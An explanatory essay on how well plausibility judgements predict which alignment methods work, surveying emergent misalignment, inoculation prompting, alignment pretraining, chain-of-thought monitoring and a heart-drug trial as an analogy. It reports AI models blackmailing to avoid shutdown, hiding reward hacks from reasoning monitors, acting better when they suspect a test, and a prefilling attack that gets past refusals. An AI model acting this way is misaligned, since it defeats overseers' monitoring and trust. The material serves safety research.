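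AI safety researchers often disagree about which proposals are good. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) asked ten of them to rate 135 AI-written research proposals. When two researchers rated the same pair of proposals without discussion, they preferred the same one only 53% of the time. Agreement rose to 68% among judgements that researchers marked as strongly confident after talking with a colleague, but these made up less than a fifth of the comparisons after discussion.

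Agreement puts a rough limit on accuracy. Suppose each researcher picks the better proposal with probability *a*, and their mistakes are independent. They agree when both are right or both are wrong, which happens with probability *a*² + (1 − *a*)². An agreement rate of 53% then implies that *a* is about 62%. If researchers share misconceptions, they will agree more often without being more accurate, so *a* could be lower. But Baig and colleagues didn't run the proposed experiments, and their researchers were rating the overall quality of the proposals, so two people could agree that an experiment will work and still disagree about whether it matters.

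Being able to name a plausible mechanism may not help much either. Wu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI*, gave six AI models questions about scientific advances between 2024 and 2026. GPT-5.4 was the best at choosing a mechanism. Given four options, it picked the approach that had led to an advance 79% of the time. When asked whether a described advance would happen at all, it was right only 49% of the time. Many of the advances that didn't happen were real results with a detail altered, so some of these questions were harder than deciding whether an idea is plausible. The models are also no longer the strongest available. But the gap is a reason to doubt that a convincing account of how a method could work is good evidence that it will.

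More recent models are better at choosing experiments. In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) gave AI models and 24 human experts eight open-ended problems in AI research, including one kind of alignment problem, making a model resist adversarial prompts. Each model or expert chose the experiments and interpreted the results, while a separate AI agent wrote all the code. Compared with the best human attempt at each problem, Claude Opus 5.5 needed less than half as much computing time to reach the same score (a ratio of 2.3, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.15 to 4.37).

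Jaffe and Sherburn also asked models to predict the score of an experiment from its description, which is close to what a plausibility screen does. They used 1,173 experiments from four of the problems and divided each prediction error by the typical change between earlier scores in the same series of experiments. Always predicting that the next score would equal the last one gave an average error of 0.61. Random variation in training and scoring made an average error below about 0.21 impossible. The best models were about halfway between these figures. Jaffe and Sherburn expect models to close 90% of the gap by October 2030 if the trend continues.

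A screen based on such a model could soon be more accurate than a committee, but there are two reasons for caution. The models saw the results of earlier experiments in the same series, so their predictions depended on somebody having run those tests. The ideas were also mostly conventional, so we don't know how well these models would judge one that looks strange. Jaffe and Sherburn classified 540 of the solutions that models submitted, and none contained a component that was new to the literature. The human experts didn't invent any either.

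### A result that researchers did not expect

In 2025 Jan Betley, Owain Evans and colleagues reported "emergent misalignment", in which fine-tuning a model on a narrow set of flawed examples makes it behave badly more broadly. They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o to answer programming requests with insecure code without telling the user. In conversations unrelated to programming, the model then gave malicious advice, deceived people and sometimes praised the Nazis.

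In 80,000 Hours' *Owain Evans on emergent misalignment, evil AI personas, and subliminal learning*, Evans describes the comparisons he and his colleagues ran. When they fine-tuned the model on nearly the same data with the flaws removed, the bad behaviour disappeared. It also mostly disappeared when the users in the training data had asked for insecure code, for example for a computer security class. So the effect depended on both the flaws in the code and the apparent deception.

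The researchers had also run a small survey asking people to predict the result without telling them what it was. Evans says people did not expect it, and he knows of no theoretical argument that had predicted it. *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment*, a follow-up study, reports that the experts in the survey found the result "highly unexpected". If those experts had screened proposals by plausibility, they might well have rejected an experiment testing whether training a model on insecure code makes it praise Nazis.

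This is a single case, and it became famous because it was surprising. Researchers have presumably had many other odd hypotheses that turned out to be false, and nobody surveyed experts about those. The case shows that expert judgement misses some real effects, but not how many. The experts also missed a harmful side effect rather than a method that worked, which is more of a problem for screens. Reviewers who judge whether a method could achieve its purpose may admit it without asking what else it could do, and here the experts would not have known what to ask about.

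### Ranking proposals instead of rejecting them

So far we have assumed that the researchers can test all 1,000 proposals. If they can run only 200 tests, even a mediocre screen is worth using, because they have to leave out 800 proposals anyway. If they choose 200 at random, they can expect 20 working methods. If they choose with the skill of the trial investigators, whose forecasts ranked a successful trial above an unsuccessful one 76% of the time, they can expect about 51, under the same assumption about bell curves. With a screen as accurate as the favourable laboratory estimate, they can expect 92. Reviewers who do no better than a coin toss would still find 20, so the researchers would lose only the time spent on reviewing.

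A ban has to meet a higher standard than a ranking because it keeps a proposal from being tested even when there is money for it. Ignoring the harm of false positives, rejecting such a proposal makes sense only if its chance of working is below *C*/*V*. If the test costs $1,000 and a working method is worth $10 million, the threshold is one in 10,000. Reviewers would have to tell a one-in-10,000 idea from a one-in-100 idea, and there is little evidence that they can. When the trial investigators gave percentages for their main outcome, 98% of their answers were multiples of five, apart from a few simple fractions and near-certainties such as 1% and 99%.

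The judgement is much easier when a proposal has no causal path to the model's behaviour, but few proposals are like that.

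## Alignment methods that sounded implausible and worked

Some alignment methods that do well in tests might have struck a reviewer as misguided. The clearest case is inoculation prompting, which two research teams reported on the same day in October 2025. It is used when training data would teach a model something useful along with something bad. The developer leaves the answers in the data unchanged but adds an instruction that asks for the bad behaviour. After fine-tuning, the developer removes the instruction, and the model behaves badly less often than if it had been trained without the instruction.

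A reasonable objection is that fine-tuning usually makes a model better at whatever the examples show, and these examples show it behaving badly when asked to.

### Spanish answers in capital letters

Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, started with a harmless case. They rewrote the answers to short maths questions so that every answer was both in Spanish and in capital letters. When they fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on these answers, it also used Spanish and capitals on unrelated questions. They then fine-tuned a fresh copy with the instruction "You always speak in Spanish" before every example. Once they removed the instruction, this copy almost never answered in Spanish, but it still often wrote in capitals. Another copy, trained with an instruction to write in capitals and tested without it, answered in Spanish with almost no capitals.

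The method also worked when the two habits appeared in separate examples. When half the training answers were in Spanish and half in French, ordinary fine-tuning produced a model that answered in Spanish about 60% of the time. When Tan and colleagues added the Spanish instruction only to the Spanish examples, the fine-tuned model reliably answered in French.

The separation wasn't perfect, because asking for Spanish also made GPT-4.1 learn capitals less well. The researchers couldn't explain why. This didn't happen with Qwen2.5-7B, a smaller open model, but its results depended on the wording of the test. After being inoculated against Spanish, it answered in capitalised English 35% of the time when the test began with "You are a helpful assistant", and 75% of the time when the researchers added "Be concise".

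### "You are a malicious, evil assistant"

Tan and colleagues then tried the method on emergent misalignment, using three datasets. One contained insecure code, another contained answers that exploit flaws in their scoring (reward hacking), and the third expressed unpopular tastes, such as a fondness for out-of-tune recorder solos. All three made GPT-4.1 more likely to give malicious answers to unrelated questions.

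The researchers put "You are a malicious, evil assistant" before every training example and fine-tuned the model again. They then removed the instruction, asked eight open-ended questions 100 times each, and had another model grade the answers. Misaligned answers became much rarer with all three datasets. The model trained on insecure code still wrote insecure code, so the instruction had not simply stopped it from learning.

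Any instruction might have reduced emergent misalignment, simply by making the test situation different from the one in training. To check this, the researchers wrote a placebo. One of their successful instructions said that the model's code often has a subtle error. The placebo had nearly the same wording but said only that users often ask for code, and it didn't reduce emergent misalignment.

They also used the method against backdoors, which make a model misbehave when a secret phrase appears. They mixed 6,000 examples of insecure code that contained such a phrase with 6,000 examples of secure code that didn't. Telling the model it was evil only when an unusual token appeared largely prevented the backdoor from working, even when the instruction didn't identify the phrase. Simply calling the model evil was much less effective, perhaps because this fitted only half of the examples.

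### The proposed explanation and a test of it

Tan and colleagues suggest that training changes a model less when the examples are less surprising to it. The arithmetic of training makes this plausible. A model works out its probabilities from a raw score for each possible fragment of text. If *z* is the correct fragment's score and *p* its probability, the loss −log *p* changes with *z* as follows:

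∂(−log *p*)/∂*z* = −(1 − *p*)

Training pushes the correct fragment's score up with a force of 1 − *p*, where *p* is the probability the model already gives that fragment. If the model gives a Spanish word a 1% chance of coming next, the force is 0.99. If an instruction has already raised that chance to 90%, the force is only 0.1. Asking for Spanish therefore leaves training little to change about the language, but the model still gives capitals a low probability and has to learn them.

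The researchers tested this idea by changing what an instruction meant to the model. They first fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B to answer in German after "You are Alice" and in Spanish after "You are Bob". They then fine-tuned it on German answers only. When "You are a helpful assistant" came before each answer in this second stage, the model started to answer in German even as Bob. When "You are Alice" came first instead, it kept answering in Spanish as Bob. "You are Alice" did not have this effect when the researchers skipped the first stage.

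This is good evidence for the explanation. "You are Alice" doesn't mention German, so it could make German less surprising only to a model that had already learned to expect it from Alice. The results were less clear in another version of the experiment, where Alice wrote in capitals and Bob in Spanish. "You are Bob" worked about as well as a direct request for Spanish, but "You are Alice" worked less well than a direct request for capitals.

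Another result fits the explanation badly. Models can pick up a preference from seemingly unrelated data, which researchers call subliminal learning. Tan and colleagues instructed GPT-4.1 to love owls and had it write lists of random numbers. A second copy, fine-tuned on those lists, named the owl as its favourite animal 25% of the time, up from about 10%. An instruction to love owls during fine-tuning prevented this increase, but so did an instruction to hate owls, which should make a love of owls more surprising. An instruction to love birds did not prevent it. The researchers suspect that the model was really learning to favour the word "owl".

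### A formula for choosing the instruction

In *Inoculation Prompting*, the second team (Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues, 2025) worked mostly with small open models. In one experiment they fine-tuned Qwen 2 on programming answers that all cheated by returning the exact value a visible test checked for. They added instructions such as "Your code should only work on the provided test case". With two of the four instructions they tried, the model wrote correct programs more often than before fine-tuning, even though the fine-tuning data contained no honest answers. The researchers think it learned the format and syntax without the cheating. Unrelated instructions, such as not to write in C#, did much worse.

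The method also made a model rely less on a misleading cue in restaurant reviews, reduced flattery in a maths task and made replies to Reddit posts less toxic.

Wichers and colleagues also proposed a mathematical model. In it, *T*(*M*, *C*) is how strongly model *M* shows a trait in context *C*. *M*₀ is the model before fine-tuning, and *M*ₛ is the model after fine-tuning with instruction *s*. *C*₀ is an ordinary context, and *C*ₛ is the same context with *s* added. *T*\* is the level of the trait that training rewards.

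They assume that fine-tuning succeeds completely, so the model reaches *T*\* when the instruction is present. The trait then changes by *T*\* − *T*(*M*₀, *C*ₛ) in that context. They also assume that a fixed fraction *k* of this change carries over to ordinary use:

*T*(*M*ₛ, *C*₀) − *T*(*M*₀, *C*₀) = *k*[*T*\* − *T*(*M*₀, *C*ₛ)]

Suppose a model scores 30 out of 100 for flattery, training rewards a score of 80, and *k* is 1. Fine-tuning without an instruction raises flattery to 80. If an instruction raises the original model's score to 60, training adds only 20 points, so the final score in ordinary use is 50. If the instruction raises the original model's score to 80, the final score stays at 30, and if it raises it to 90, the final score falls to 20.

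The formula predicts that the instruction that most strongly brings out the bad trait before training will work best. Developers can easily measure the strength of this effect. Its correlation with how well each instruction worked was 0.90 for the restaurant reviews, 0.69 for the Reddit replies, and 0.57 for both the flattery task and a programming task with a model called Mixtral.

The formula also predicts that inoculation will fail if the instruction also brings out the wanted trait. When the researchers fine-tuned GPT-4.1 mini on playful, brief answers and asked for brevity, the model learned to be playful but not brief. When they used empathetic, playful answers and asked for playfulness, it learned neither trait. Playful answers tend to be empathetic, so the instruction made both traits unsurprising. Across 32 comparisons, *k* was consistently close to 1.

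Yet the formula can't explain the Qwen 2 result. None of the instructions made that model cheat before fine-tuning, perhaps because nobody had yet trained it to follow instructions. The formula therefore predicts that requests for cheating would work no better than the unrelated instructions, but they worked much better. Small changes in wording also mattered more than the formula suggests. In the flattery task, "Behave as if the above solution is correct" worked far better than the same sentence beginning with "Respond". The formula also only connects one behavioural score to another, without describing what changes inside the model.

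### Rival explanations and failures

Two of Tan's co-authors, Riché and Warncke, later argued in *Conditionalization Confounds Inoculation Prompting Results* (2026) that part of the effect has a different cause. In experiments based on seven setups from the two papers, they also tried irrelevant instructions, such as a statement that Venus is the only planet that spins clockwise. In five of the setups, at least one irrelevant instruction noticeably suppressed a trait. They think a model that always sees the same sentence during training can learn to show its new habits only when that sentence is present. This would weaken both good and bad habits, and inoculation often did suppress the trait they wanted to keep.

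If the effect of inoculation depends on the exact wording of the instruction, varying the wording should undo it. Riché and Warncke rephrased the instruction in thousands of ways. The wanted trait usually came back, but in most cases so did some of the unwanted trait. They still think that when inoculation works well, it works mainly by targeting the unwanted trait. They used small models and a single training run for each result, so they couldn't determine how much of the effect each explanation accounts for.

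Their results show that a single placebo isn't enough, because the effect of an irrelevant sentence may range from none to large. A later replication, *Inoculation Prompting Composes With Alignment Pretraining*, tested three models with 6.9 billion weights each and got more encouraging results. A strong inoculation instruction cut emergent misalignment from about 7% to 0.3% or less, and instructions that asked for the bad trait did better than placebos.

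More worryingly, the bad behaviour may still be there. Tan and colleagues found that an instruction mentioning only the security of the model's code could bring back broad misalignment. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) studied models fine-tuned to identify as Adolf Hitler. With one inoculation instruction, they never did so in ordinary use, but they did in 90% of answers when the researchers restored the instruction. A different inoculation instruction reduced misaligned answers only from 11% to 6%, and some harmless-looking prompts made them much more common.

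*Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) applied the idea at an earlier stage of training and found the same weakness. One misalignment score rose from 0.21 to 0.51 when the prompt mentioned a quarantine. *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) reports that the behaviour returns more strongly when a prompt puts the model in an internal state like its state during training. Similarity of internal state predicted the behaviour's return better than similarity of wording did, but the evidence is only correlational.

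Inoculation can also remove too much of what developers want to keep. In one task in *Neologism Inoculation Prompting* (2026), the ordinary method cut leakage of the unwanted trait by about two-thirds in a Qwen model, but retention of the wanted trait fell from 90% to 19%. In another model, leakage hardly changed. *Why Inoculation Prompting Fails on Sycophancy* points out that a model that stops agreeing with a false claim should also give the right answer, which inoculated models rarely did.

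Developers may also struggle to find an instruction that works. *Inoculation Adapters* (2026) reports that before fine-tuning, models often did not behave badly when asked to, possibly because they refused. Alex Mallen, who worked on the second team's paper, notes that fine-tuning seems to need specific instructions, which developers can write only if they know how the model will misbehave. In reinforcement learning, however, general instructions worked well for Anthropic.

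By the time Tan and colleagues presented *Inoculation Prompting* at a conference in 2026, they had changed the verb in its title from "suppress" to "reduce". The change seems right, because several groups have found that inoculation makes bad behaviour rarer in ordinary use but doesn't reliably remove it.

The method easily passes the causal-path test because it changes the model's weights, but a sceptical reviewer might still have rejected it as implausible. Wichers and colleagues had found that asking for cheating did little harm to performance even when every training answer was honest. In the discussion below *Inoculation prompting*, the post that announced both papers, one reader said this seemed to imply that developers could ask for malicious behaviour before every example, good or bad, and get a well-behaved model after removing the request. The reader wrote that this "just seems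 implausible".

The second team had already seen something similar. When half of the programming answers were honest and half cheated, they asked for cheating every time, and the model still programmed better than it had before training. But because of their backdoor results, Tan's team expected the method to be much less effective on mixed data. Reasoning alone could not have settled this, and one of the researchers suggested further experiments.

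### Adding texts about well-behaved AI

Developers pretrain a model on a huge general collection of text before they fine-tune it. This text includes novels in which AI turns on its makers and research papers about how AI might deceive people. *Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026) asked whether models learn from such texts how an AI is supposed to behave.

The researchers compared four models with 6.9 billion weights each, all trained on about 550 billion tokens (fragments of text). The first was trained on ordinary web text, and the second on the same kind of text with most discussion of AI removed. For the third and fourth, the researchers added artificial documents that made up about 1% of the training text. The third model's documents described AI systems behaving badly in high-stakes situations, and the fourth's described them behaving well. Other AI models wrote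 these documents in styles such as news articles, research papers and science fiction.

The test had 4,174 questions, each with a good and a bad action. In one, the model is designing its successor and can make it loyal either to the developers' goals or to the model's own. The researchers based the added documents on 2,671 of the questions and held back the other 1,503 to see whether the effect would extend to them. The table shows how often each model chose the bad action before any fine-tuning.

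| Training text | Questions used for the documents | Held-back questions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Badly behaved AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Well-behaved AI added | 9% | 6% |

Tice and colleagues then gave all four models the same further training in following instructions and behaving safely. With a standing instruction to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained on documents about well-behaved AI chose the bad action 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the model trained on ordinary text. The documents also worked when added only in the last 1% of training. Without the standing instruction, the model given them late chose the bad action about 15% of the time after the further training, compared with 13% for the model given them throughout. Adding the documents lowered average scores on general ability by two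 to four percentage points.

The effects are large, and the held-back questions show that the model hadn't just memorised the right answers. But picking the better of two described actions is much easier than behaving well during a long task, and the models were too small for more realistic tests. The budget allowed only one training run of each kind. The added documents also did not protect models against emergent misalignment.

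One result doesn't fit the simplest explanation, that models act like the AI they read about. After the further training, the model that had read about badly behaved AI chose the bad action less often than the model trained on ordinary text. Perhaps it had learned to recognise bad behaviour, which would make the behaviour easier to train away. Tice and colleagues also can't fully explain why adding a small number of documents near the end of training had almost as much effect as spreading ten times as many throughout.

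A plausibility screen would probably have admitted this experiment. Several writers had already suggested that stories about dangerous AI might be self-fulfilling, and because models imitate text, it was easy to imagine how this might happen. But a reviewer might have guessed wrong about which intervention would help more. Removing the worrying texts helped much less than adding reassuring ones, although it seems at least as sensible.

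A reviewer worried about cost could have asked for the version that added documents at the end to be tested first. Each full training run took about 20,000 GPU-hours, or $40,000 at $2 an hour. Adding documents at the end used only a billion extra tokens. If cost is proportional to the amount of text, the extra computing would cost less than $100, not counting the expense of writing the documents and training the original model.

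### Teaching the reasons for good behaviour

In 2025 Anthropic reported that AI models from several companies, including its own, sometimes blackmailed an engineer in a fictional scenario to avoid being shut down. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes how the company tried to fix this.

Researchers began with what they call the obvious first step, training on cases like the test. They wrote thousands of scenarios in which an AI could reach its goal by doing something unethical, and fine-tuned Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 answers in which the AI didn't. The rate of misbehaviour across three tests (blackmail, sabotaging research and framing someone for a crime) fell only from 22% to 15%. Training on answers to the same kind of scenario that also discussed the ethics of the choice reduced the rate to about 3%, and using almost three times as much of this data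 reduced it to about 1%.

The researchers then trained a model on conversations in which a user, not the AI, faces an ethical dilemma and asks for advice. This data looked much less like the test, but three million tokens of it worked as well on the test as 85 million tokens of test-like cases. The model trained on advice also did best on a separate automated audit of many kinds of misbehaviour, whereas training on test-like cases had not reduced misbehaviour on that audit. A developer who ran only the original test would have missed this difference.

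The quality of the advice mattered. Claude had rewritten every answer to fit its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should think and act. Without this step, misbehaviour on the test was 19% instead of about 1%.

Researchers also trained models on documents about the constitution and on fictional stories about admirable AI characters. In one experiment this reduced blackmail from 65% to 19%, although the stories weren't about blackmail and many just described difficult conversations. In a smaller model, the benefit lasted through later reinforcement learning. An even odder change was to add descriptions of software tools to ordinary safety training. The model improved faster on the blackmail tests, even though the tools were of no use for the training task.

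Kutasov and colleagues have hypotheses about these findings but say they can't fully explain some of them, including why models learn the constitution better from documents than from conversations. They wrote many of the stories to show good mental health, such as a character who handles self-criticism well, but admit that any stories about kind AI might work too. Anthropic was also testing its own methods on its own models, and even a broad audit can miss things.

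No sensible plausibility screen would have rejected training on a few million tokens of good advice, which takes little compute and is obviously harmless. But a team with time for only one experiment might well have chosen a less effective method if it had ranked the options by plausibility. Most people would expect examples of an AI refusing to blackmail anyone to prevent blackmail better than examples of an AI advising somebody else.

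### Scripture and contemplative prompts

Giving a model religious or contemplative text is the closest thing to prayer in alignment research. The text can affect the model's answers because it becomes part of the input, which a blessing of the data centre does not.

*Contemplative Artificial Intelligence* (2025) proposes building AI around four principles and gives a reason for each. Mindfulness would help a model detect hidden goals and biases in its own processing. Emptiness would keep it from fixating on a single objective, and non-duality would remove the sense of a separate self competing with others. Boundless care would lead it to try to relieve suffering. These reasons come largely from ideas about human minds, and it is unclear what computation inside a language model would correspond to emptiness. All four principles would still pass a review that required only a plausible-sounding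 mechanism.

In a Hudson Institute commentary, Bill Drexel cites working papers by Tim Hwang, who runs the Institute for a Christian Machine Intelligence. Hwang found that giving a model scripture improved its scores on moral reasoning, but any passage about virtue might cue the model to give a moral answer. To show that the scripture itself was responsible, researchers would need to compare it with a secular ethics text of the same length and with a text unrelated to morality. Tan and colleagues' placebo is a good example of this kind of control.

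Higher scores for moral reasoning also don't guarantee better behaviour. Drexel himself mentions that professional ethicists behave no better than their colleagues in other departments. The case for scripture is therefore much weaker than the case for inoculation prompting, but the missing comparisons would be easy and cheap to run. Running them would be a better response than rejecting the idea because it sounds religious.

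### Did the researchers have a plausible mechanism all along?

A defender of the plausibility rule could reply that these methods sounded implausible only to outsiders, just as vaccination might to someone who has never heard of the immune system. Wichers and colleagues expected that asking for a behaviour would stop the model from learning to do it unasked. Tice and colleagues tested a hypothesis that others had already published. Kutasov and colleagues gave three reasons for expecting the constitution documents to work.

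This reply is largely right. Two teams came up with inoculation prompting independently, which would be unlikely if experts found it absurd. They also had a clue from the original work on emergent misalignment, where training on insecure code did much less harm if the user had asked for insecure code. None of these methods resembles homeopathy, because no well-established finding implied that they couldn't work. If the rule requires only a mechanism that specialists find believable, all three would have passed.

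But the rule then excludes very little, because researchers rarely test a method without some idea of why it might work, and *Contemplative Artificial Intelligence* shows how easily someone can supply a mechanism. To be more selective, reviewers would have to judge whether the proposed mechanism is correct, and the history of inoculation prompting shows why that is risky.

In the discussion below the announcement of the two papers, a researcher on the project explained that the original theory was about obedience. If developers ask a model to cheat, it is following instructions when it cheats, so training never rewards it for disobeying. The researcher no longer thought this was the main reason the method works. The researcher now guessed that the instruction makes the model behave worse than the training data, so fitting the data does not require strengthening a cheating persona. This was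 disappointing, because the first mechanism would probably have worked more generally.

Similarly, a mistaken theory led Cade to lithium, which worked as a treatment. A reviewer who recognized in early 2025 that the obedience theory was wrong might have rejected a useful method for that reason.

The researchers' hypotheses were still valuable. Without the idea that inoculation makes behaviour less surprising, nobody would have thought of Alice and Bob. The second team's formula gave developers an easy way to discard weak instructions. But both hypotheses helped because somebody tested them in experiments.

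Like ether, aspirin and lithium, these methods are well known because they worked, so they can't tell us how often strange proposals succeed.

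## Methods with a plausible mechanism that failed or misled

Reviewers can also make the opposite mistake and trust a method because its mechanism sounds right. In the 1980s many doctors gave heart attack survivors drugs to suppress early beats in the heart's lower chambers (ventricular ectopy). Survivors with many early beats were more likely to die suddenly, usually because their heart rhythm had broken down completely. The drugs made early beats much rarer, so doctors expected them to prevent deaths, and a reviewer screening for plausibility would have had no reason to reject them.

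### The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial

Investigators tested this idea in the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST). Twenty-seven clinical centres began enrolling patients in June 1987, according to Veeva's trial record, *Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial*. Patients first took encainide, flecainide or moricizine openly, so that doctors could see whether the drug suppressed their early beats. Only those who responded entered the randomised comparison, in which they received either the drug or a placebo without knowing which. The drugs had therefore already worked in every patient in the comparison, by the measure doctors had been using.

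In April 1989 the investigators stopped giving encainide and flecainide because too many patients on them were dying. After an average of ten months, 63 of the 755 patients on these drugs had died, compared with 26 of the 743 on placebo, according to NEJM Journal Watch. That is 8.3% against 3.5%, or about one extra death for every 21 patients treated. The final report, *Mortality and morbidity in patients receiving encainide, flecainide, or placebo* (1991), gives the causes of death.

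| Cause of death | Encainide or flecainide (755 patients) | Placebo (743 patients) |
|---|---|---|
| Arrhythmia | 43 | 16 |
| Other heart problems | 17 | 5 |
| Causes outside the heart | 3 | 5 |
| Total | 63 | 26 |

The largest excess was in deaths from arrhythmia, which the drugs were supposed to prevent.

The investigators continued with moricizine, the third drug, under a new protocol. *The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial* (1992) explains that they looked for patients more likely to have serious arrhythmias and enrolled them between 4 and 90 days after a heart attack. They stopped this part of the trial early in August 1991, again because of excess deaths.

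### Why a surrogate outcome can mislead

Patients want to survive, and few would care about early heartbeats that did them no harm. Doctors had used the suppression of early beats as a surrogate outcome for survival. Let α be how much a drug reduces early beats, β the number of deaths that each unit of reduction prevents, and γ the number of deaths the drug prevents in other ways, which is negative if it causes deaths. Then

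deaths prevented = αβ + γ

Before the trial, doctors had measured α and found it was large. They had no good estimate of β, only a correlation between early beats and sudden death. A badly damaged heart could cause both, and in that case suppressing the beats would save nobody. They also knew little about γ in these patients.

CAST measured the drugs' total effect, which was about 4.8 extra deaths per 100 patients. It couldn't separate the effect of suppressing early beats from the drugs' other effects. Suppression may have done nothing, or it may have prevented one death per 100 patients while the drugs caused almost six others by a different route.

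A behavioural evaluation is also a surrogate, because developers want a model to behave well in use but can only measure how it behaves in a test. The problem can be worse than in medicine because training adjusts a model's weights in whatever way improves the score, whereas flecainide's molecule wasn't repeatedly modified to improve heart-monitor readings. Ulurmak and Kurban (2026) reviewed 373 studies in *EvalSafetyGap* and concluded that safety scores can improve while the property they represent remains uncertain. They also warn that researchers can't identify the cause of a misleading score from the score alone.

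### Penalising a model for writing about shortcuts

Many AI models write out their reasoning before they answer. Developers can search this text for signs of shortcuts such as reward hacking. OpenAI's *CoT Monitoring* reports that an AI monitor that could read the reasoning caught reward hacking in programming tasks much better than one that saw only the model's actions and outputs.

A further step is to penalise a model whenever its reasoning mentions a shortcut. The rationale is that a model that never plans to cheat should cheat less often. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, October 2026) describes a Google training run that accidentally did this, because a penalty for shortcuts also covered the model's written reasoning.

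Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) gives the detailed figures, which Cheng (2026) quotes in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* on LessWrong. During training, words associated with hacking became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning, but features of its solutions that suggest reward hacking became 26% more common. The model failed to mention 11.2% of its reward hacks at the start of training and 36.4% by the end. If the total number of hacks also rose by 26%, the number of unmentioned ones roughly quadrupled (1.26 × 36.4 / 11.2 ≈ 4.1). A developer who looked only at the model's reasoning would have thought the penalty was working.

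This was a small run that did not contribute to any production model. Google compared it with a similar run in which the penalty no longer covered the reasoning. In that run, the model mentioned hacking about as often at the end as at the start. The comparison is good evidence that the penalty made the model mention hacking less, but weaker evidence that it also made the model hack more, since models can discover more shortcuts during training anyway.

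Simple arithmetic shows why the penalty was likely to backfire. Suppose a solution that passes the tests earns a reward of 1, an honest attempt passes with probability *q*, and a shortcut always passes. Mentioning a shortcut costs λ. The expected rewards are then

- *q* for an honest attempt
- 1 − λ for a shortcut that the model mentions
- 1 for a shortcut that it doesn't mention

If λ is greater than 1 − *q*, honesty gets more reward than a shortcut the model mentions, but no value of λ makes honesty get more reward than a shortcut the model doesn't mention. Training can reinforce a behavior only if the model sometimes does it, and this model already left 11.2% of its hacks unmentioned.

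OpenAI had seen the same thing in a deliberate experiment in 2025. Its researchers concluded that penalising such thoughts "can cause a model to hide its intent" (quoted in Intelligibberish's *Punish an AI for Cheating and It Learns to Hide*, 2026).

Other accidents seem to have done less damage. OpenAI later discovered that, in some training runs, the AI graders that helped set rewards could see the model's reasoning. It found no clear sign that this had made the reasoning less useful for monitoring. In *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*, a reviewer at Redwood Research mostly agreed with OpenAI's analysis. According to *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*, Anthropic made a similar mistake with about 8% of the written reasoning in training that affected three of its models. We can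 work out from the arithmetic which way a penalty pushes a model, but not how large the effect will be in a particular run.

### Training against covert behaviour

In September 2025 OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for deception, published a study of covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule or deliberately doing badly on a test. The researchers trained two OpenAI models, o3 and o4-mini, to reason about a set of written principles against deception before acting. They then tested the models in more than 180 environments that differed from the training data. The rate of covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4% in o3 and from 8.7% to 0.3% in o4-mini.

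The researchers hoped that the models had learned to apply the principles, but the models may also have become better at recognising tests. They often wrote in their reasoning that they might be in one. Covert actions became less common when the researchers edited the reasoning to strengthen this suspicion, and more common when they removed it. The researchers therefore couldn't rule out that recognising tests accounted for part of the improvement.

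We can work out how large that part could be. Suppose a model always behaves well when it recognises a test, which happens in a share *a* of cases, and otherwise acts covertly at a rate *r*. The measured rate is then

(1 − *a*)*r*

If *r* is 26% and the model recognises half the tests, the measured rate is 13%. If training raises *a* to 98.5% and leaves *r* unchanged, the measured rate falls to 0.4%, although the model behaves no better when it doesn't suspect a test.

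This is an extreme case, because few models are likely to recognise nearly every test. If *a* rose only to 75%, *r* would have to fall to 1.6% to produce the same score. The training would then have worked well, but the rate of covert actions outside recognised tests would still be four times the published figure.

It is hard to find out what *a* is because we can't rely on a model to mention its suspicions. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) reports a comparison of two versions of Claude by UK government researchers, who asked the models after each interaction whether it had been a test. Opus 4.6 identified tests 45.5% of the time, up from 12.5% for Opus 4.5. But it mentioned being in a test without prompting only 2.3% of the time, down from 11.0%.

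Ordinary fine-tuning may also make models better at telling tests from real use. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) compared successive versions of two open models. The models' internal activity already differed between test questions and ordinary conversations before fine-tuning, and the difference was easier to detect afterwards. The paper also mentions an outside evaluator who declined to give a verdict on one company's model because its responses so often mentioned being in a test.

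But recognising a test doesn't always change a model's behaviour. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* cites a study of open reasoning models in which adding or removing remarks about being tested had at most a small effect on their answers. It also cites a study that altered test awareness inside several models and found effects that differed in size and even direction. The rival explanation could therefore matter for o3 but not for another model.

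The OpenAI and Apollo researchers tested the models on tasks unlike the training data. This is a strength, since Kutasov and colleagues found that training on cases like the test improved the test score but not the results of a broader audit. But a new task doesn't solve the problem if the model can still detect that it is being tested.

### Refusals that depend on the first few words

In 2024 Xiangyu Qi and colleagues found that training models to refuse dangerous requests had mostly changed the first few tokens (words or parts of words) of their answers. Developers hope this training will teach a model to recognise the danger.

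The probability of a whole answer *y* to a request *x* is the product of the probabilities of its fragments:

P(*y* | *x*) = P(*y*₁ | *x*) · P(*y*₂ | *x*, *y*₁) · P(*y*₃ | *x*, *y*₁, *y*₂) · …

In the models that Qi and colleagues studied, safety training greatly changed the first few factors, which made "I cannot" a likely opening. The later factors stayed much closer to those of the original model. Changing the first few factors is enough to do well on an ordinary test, because an answer that begins with "I cannot" nearly always continues as a refusal. Even a model with no safety training usually refuses if somebody writes those words at the start of its answer.

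But an attacker may be able to write the start of the answer as well as the prompt. Beginning the answer with "Sure, here are the steps" bypasses the opening words, where training changed the models' probabilities most, and the models often went on to give the steps. An evaluation in which the models always chose their own opening words would not have revealed this.

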